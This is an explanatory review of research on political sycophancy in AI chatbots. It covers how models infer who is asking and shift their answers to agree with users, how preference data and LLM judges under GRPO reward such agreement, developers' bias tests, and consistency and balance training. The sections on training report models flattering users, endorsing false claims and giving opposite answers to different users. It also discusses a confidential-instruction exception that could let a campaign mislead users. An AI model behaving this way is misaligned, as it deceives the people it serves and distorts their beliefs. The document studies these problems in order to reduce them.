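None of these studies measured whether tailored answers changed anyone's beliefs. Timoneda and Bisbee and colleagues ran their experiments without human users, and Jain and colleagues asked students to rate explanations but didn't track their opinions. The persuasion experiments described earlier found that part of a chatbot's influence lasted at least a month, but those chatbots argued for a position the researchers assigned instead of adapting their position to the user.

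Users and models may also influence each other. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) points out that little is known about how people shift a model's stance during a conversation, or how that shift then affects those people. A user might express a mild suspicion about an election, get a hedged reply and return the next day more suspicious, with the earlier conversation stored in the model's memory. Two weeks may be too short to see such a cycle.

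Kelley and Riedl warn that people may take a sympathetic, hesitant reply as agreement even when the model hasn't changed its position. The driver and the campaigner could then each believe the chatbot was on their side, although transcripts would show that it had told them the same thing.

Researchers could test for lasting effects by randomly assigning volunteers to use a chatbot with memory on or off and following both groups for several months. At regular intervals, they would need to survey what the volunteers believe and how sure they are, and ask each person's chatbot the same factual questions. If the chatbots' answers diverged before the volunteers' beliefs did, that would be good evidence that the tailoring was changing people's minds.

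## Why models tailor their answers, and attempts to limit it

These shifts come in large part from how developers train chatbots. A model first learns to recognize different kinds of people, and later training can reward it for agreeing with them.

### Recognizing who is asking

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Information about the writer improves these predictions. For example, someone who has called a road charge "a war on motorists" will probably go on to oppose it. The model therefore comes to associate words, places and occupations with particular opinions. Timoneda cites a 2024 study by Staab and others in which models accurately inferred personal details that the writers had never stated.

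At this point the model isn't a chatbot. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may simply continue with a similar question about Germany. Developers then train it on examples of requests and good responses, a step called instruction tuning, and it learns to answer "Paris". Researchers have managed this with as few as 1,000 examples.

The associations matter most when a user gives only a label, such as "conservative". *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model must then infer what a conservative thinks about the question to move toward that view. When a user states an opinion, the model doesn't have to infer it. Among the 13 models in the study, some responded more to labels and others to stated opinions. A developer who stops a model from echoing opinions may therefore still have to address its response to labels.

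The associations explain how a model can tailor its answers, but not why it would. A pollster also knows what conservatives tend to think, but doesn't adopt their views when talking to them.

### Rewarding agreement

The usual explanation is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The chatbot writes multiple answers to the same prompt, typically four to nine, and people rank them. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Developers then adjust the chatbot until it produces answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to rank agreeable answers higher, the chatbot learns to agree.

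Ethan Perez and colleagues (2023) and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2024) did much of the early work on this problem. Sharma's team found sycophancy in five AI assistants and argued that human preferences may reward it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of such preferences in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an LLM judge to score how much each answer agreed with the user, and checked whether people had preferred the more agreeable answer.

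| Source of the preferences | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: paid workers choosing the more helpful answer | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena: visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People only slightly preferred answers that agreed with the user, often because the user was right. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, agreeable answers led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Whether people reward flattery therefore depends a lot on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to judge.

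The study doesn't rule out human feedback as a cause, because the researchers didn't train a model on these collections to see what it would learn. They point out that a model rewarded for agreeing with people who are right may learn that agreeing is good in general.

### How a small preference grows

Developers also use LLM judges in place of human raters, and a judge needs a scoring guide. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus write guides for 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with each guide and, separately, with guides that favored the opposite qualities.

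Their training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt. It gives each answer an advantage, *A*:

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *r* is the answer's score, *μ* is the group's average score and *σ* is its standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. (The full formula adds a tiny number to *σ* to avoid dividing by zero.) Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

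If a judge gives three blunt answers 7 points each and an agreeable answer 9, the average is 7.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. The agreeable answer's advantage, which is its distance above the average divided by the standard deviation, is 1.5 ÷ 0.87, or about 1.73. If the judge gives the agreeable answer only 7.2, the average falls to 7.05 and the standard deviation to 0.087, but the advantage is still about 1.73. A judge with a slight but consistent preference for agreeable answers can therefore train a model toward agreement about as strongly as a judge with a large one.

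In the experiment, models trained with guides for desirable qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time after 1,000 training steps, compared with 36.9% for those trained with guides for the opposite qualities. Inappropriate agreement means endorsing a claim that needs correcting, or failing to challenge it. The gap between the two groups grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3.0 after 1,000. It appeared for all 20 qualities, but the researchers had picked qualities that seemed likely to produce it, and 20 random qualities had effects in both directions. A kindly worded guide can therefore teach a model to agree too much, but we can't infer from this experiment how often commercial guides do.

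### Fitting the agreement to the user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested how finished models respond to information about the user. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented people and gave them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the right person just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, which is good evidence that the models were responding to the match between the person and the message.

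Long conversations had a smaller effect. Personal conversations raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when they came from someone else. An equally long series of math, science and coding questions lowered it by 1.5 points. Jain and colleagues had found that unrelated filler made two models more sycophantic, so the effect of length may depend on the model and the conversation's content.

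Users can also signal that they don't want an argument. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but only 14% of messages from users who seemed open to it. Among the human preferences, agreement was also more popular in conversations with closed-minded users. This fits the idea that feedback teaches models when agreement is welcome, although other stages of training could produce the same result.

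Kelley and Riedl likewise report that models become more open to a user's position when they predict that the user wants validation. On factual exam questions, though, personal details didn't systematically increase sycophancy, and the models gave way because the user objected, regardless of who the user was.

### What developers want from their models

OpenAI's published standard for its models is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. On politics, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) allows a model to mirror the user's tone, but says the slant of the question must not change the model's reasoning, its facts or the range of views it covers.

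OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) applies a similar rule to distressed users. A model should acknowledge their feelings without endorsing unfounded beliefs. For example, if a user is upset because they believe newscasters are reading their thoughts, the model should sympathize without confirming the belief. The model may also vary practical details, such as which crisis line it recommends.

The *Model Spec* also asks the model to change the substance of its answer in some cases where what users reveal about themselves bears on safety. For example, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for a user who is curious, but refuse if the user wants the figure in order to build the bomb.

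*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets out Anthropic's aims for how Claude handles politics: it should be accurate and thorough, use neutral terms where possible, avoid unsolicited opinions and be able to make the best case for most viewpoints. Anthropic has also trained its models on short descriptions of character. One describes answering so that nobody could identify the model as liberal or conservative. Under another, it isn't the model's place to push people to challenge their perspectives. That should discourage lectures, but a model could also follow it by not fully correcting a user's false belief, which would conflict with the aim of accuracy.

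These rules give a lot of freedom to companies that build products on the models. OpenAI says that users and developers can override most of the Model Spec's guidelines. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists both objectivity and the ban on sycophancy in the February 2025 rules as "user level", meaning that a user's own instructions can change them. Anthropic doesn't require customers who use Claude through its programming interface to follow its standards of even-handedness, though its usage policies still apply.

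In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise does not cover campaign text bots that other companies build with OpenAI's models. The 2025 *Model Spec* tells models not to follow a company's instructions silently when doing so would mislead the user, but it makes an exception for instructions marked confidential. A campaign that tells drivers and campaigners different things has an obvious reason to mark its instructions confidential, since users could otherwise learn of them.

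OpenAI revised its Model Spec on August 18, 2026, partly to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The company describes the Model Spec as a target and doesn't claim that its models already meet it. Guo and Wolfe (2026) announced a set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure how closely its models follow the Model Spec.

### The developers' own tests

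OpenAI's political test has about 500 prompts, with five versions of a question on each of 100 topics. The versions range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative, with a neutral one in the middle. One immigration question is why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and another is why it doesn't send the military to stop an invasion.

GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, giving personal political opinions, covering the sides unequally, and refusing without good reason. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Charged liberal questions distorted the answers more than charged conservative ones, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel found the reverse for stated identities.

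OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most people aren't asking about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal a tenth of the political ones. A grader that evaluates one answer at a time also can't detect that another user got the opposite answer.

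Anthropic compares answers in pairs. Its test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request to defend the Democrats' approach to healthcare and one to defend the Republicans'. A model passes if it helps equally with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the grader, gave these scores:

| Model | Even-handedness | 
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
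| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The comparison wasn't quite equal, since Claude ran with its usual instructions and GPT-5 ran without any. The grader was an Anthropic model, but this matters less because GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The two model graders did differ over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

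Timoneda objects that both developers vary the prompt but not the user. A model could write equally good essays for and against the $5 charge, score 100% on Anthropic's test, and still tell drivers that it opposes the charge and campaigners that it supports it. Anthropic can reply that some of its prompts reflect how people with different politics might ask for help, so they may carry hints about the user. But when the hint and the request change together, nobody can separate their effects. Both tests also use a single message, which gives a model little chance to learn about the user. A developer could fix this by adding conversations that end with the same question and differ only in what the user said before it, as Timoneda's do.

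### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training addresses the user's influence more directly. Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested two forms of it on Google's Gemma and Gemini models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). Both start with a clean prompt and a wrapped one, which adds a cue that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, the clean prompt might be "Does the $5 charge reduce pollution?", and the wrapped one might put "I drive to work and I think this charge is a scam." before the same question.

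The first form, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), works on the model's output. The model answers the clean prompt, and developers save that answer as *y*. They then train the model to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, as

*L*(*θ*) = −Σ log *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y* | *x*)

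In this formula, *x* is a wrapped prompt, *θ* is the model's parameters, and *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model answers *x* with *y*. The Σ adds up the results for all the wrapped prompts. Suppose the clean answer is "Yes". If the driver's complaint cuts the probability of "Yes" to 20%, the loss for that prompt is 1.61. If training raises the probability to 90%, the loss falls to 0.11.

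The second form, activation consistency training (ACT), works on the numbers a model computes internally for each word, called activations. Its loss is the average of

‖*h*<sub>*θ*</sub>(wrapped) − *h*<sub>0</sub>(clean)‖²

where *h*<sub>0</sub> is the original model's activations for the clean prompt and *h*<sub>*θ*</sub> is the activations of the model in training for the wrapped one. If one pair of numbers is (3, 4) for the clean prompt and (3, 2) for the wrapped one, the squared distance is 0² + 2² = 4. Irpan and colleagues compared only the words at the end that both prompts share, because training became unstable when they used every position. ACT never uses an answer. It tries to make the model process the question as though the complaint weren't there.

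They first checked whether this could work by copying a small Gemma model's activations from the clean prompt into its run on the wrapped one. This raised the rate at which the model resisted the cue from 49% to 86%. Copying a single layer raised it only to 65%, which suggests that the cue's influence is spread through the model. A chatbot company couldn't easily do this for real messages, because it would need a clean copy of each one.

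In the main experiment, the cue was a user's preference for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The table shows how often the models resisted it.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

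The Gemma models improved by 10 to 15 points, usually with little change in their accuracy on ordinary questions. Gemini had less room to improve and lost more accuracy. ACT made it 0.7 points better at resisting wrong suggestions but 2.5 points less accurate when there was no suggestion. BCT worked better, with a gain of 3.2 points and a loss of 1.2.

Using the model's own answers as training targets helps protect its accuracy. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. Using the model's own answers also saves developers from rewriting the targets whenever the rules change.

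The method's drawback is that it copies whatever the model already does. Irpan and colleagues warn that it can make a model consistently unsafe if its clean answers are unsafe. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites a 2026 study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made existing misbehavior worse.

Even without a cue, the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's test usually gave answers closer to Democrats'. Consistency training could lead models to give everyone those answers, which would stop them from telling conservatives and liberals different things but leave the slant. Irpan and colleagues also tested the method only on wrong suggestions with a known right answer, so their results don't show how well it would work on a user's identity or a disputed policy.

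### Training for balance

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the slant itself. They gave models matching requests about opposing subjects, such as gun control and gun rights. One judge scored whether the model's tone and framing were equally fair to both, and another scored how helpful the model was.

A model can be balanced but unhelpful if it hedges every answer, or helpful but slanted if it argues enthusiastically for whatever the user requests. The researchers therefore trained for balance and helpfulness together. On prompts about balance, they multiplied the balance score by a helpfulness score, so a useless answer scored zero however fair it was.

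Training on about 1,000 prompts raised the balance score of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% on balance and 76.3% on helpfulness. The trained model also reached 98% on Anthropic's paired prompts, up from 82%.

The judge awarded the most points to answers halfway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. The midpoint is a reasonable target for a dispute about values, but a poor one for a question of fact when one side is wrong. Phan and colleagues say their method doesn't change consensus positions. They also acknowledge that a model would inherit any imbalance between the two examples.

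Like the developers' tests, this training varied the subject but not the user. Phan and colleagues suggest that the same method could reduce sycophancy if the two examples came from a flatterer and a contrarian, but they haven't tried it.

### Prompts, memory and steering

Changing a model's instructions is much cheaper than retraining it. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that a small change to the prompt led many models to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. Phan and colleagues found that Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness made Claude's framing more balanced but its answers less helpful, at about the same rate, so its overall score hardly changed. The two studies measured different things, and users may well trust a cautious answer that a judge marks down for saying little.

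Limiting memory is another option. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a user's profile had much less effect when 32,000 tokens of other text separated it from the question. They propose summarizing profiles differently, or withholding them when a question calls for correction, but they tested neither. To withhold a profile, the system would first have to recognize such questions. The model could also still tailor its answers to what the user reveals in the current conversation, which was the only information about users that Timoneda's chatbots had.

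Researchers have also tried to intervene in the model's internal computations during training. Irpan and colleagues describe one method meant to discourage a model from learning sycophancy by adding a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes activations in a chosen direction. Another method uses a small detector to identify signs of sycophancy inside the reward model and lowers the score when they appear. Both methods depend on finding a pattern that represents sycophancy and not friendliness in general.

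### Keeping the useful adaptation

OpenAI's rule that tone may vary while facts stay fixed is a good one, and Kelley and Riedl defend a similar ideal, but tone and facts may be hard to separate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. If a model has learned from human writing that warm people tend to agree, a developer who asks for warmth may get agreement too.

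Removing all adaptation would be a poor solution. BCT trains a model to reproduce its clean answer, including the vocabulary and examples. If it were applied to every cue, the model would learn to explain the charge to a 10-year-old and a traffic engineer in the same words. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may learn to ignore too much. If a shopkeeper with three vans asks what the charge will cost, the model has to take the vans into account to answer "$15 a day".

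A more selective method would compare what the answers claim instead of how they are worded. Developers could train a model on pairs whose cue should change the answer, such as the number of vans, and pairs whose cue shouldn't, such as the shopkeeper's party. A judge could then list the facts and positions in each answer and penalize only the differences that the cue doesn't justify. The model could still change its tone and examples. None of these studies tested such a method on users' identities, and it would depend on a judge that can detect a missing condition or a softened claim.

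People would also have to decide which cues are relevant. That is easy for simple factual questions, because their correct answers generally don't depend on the asker, as *Who's Asking?* (2025) notes. It is harder for a question like "Is the charge a good idea?" A nurse who drives home at 5 p.m. because no bus serves her street has good reasons to dislike the charge, and a student who cycles has good reasons to like it. Most people won't say whether they mean good for themselves or for the city, so the model would have to answer both questions and make clear which answer depends on the user.
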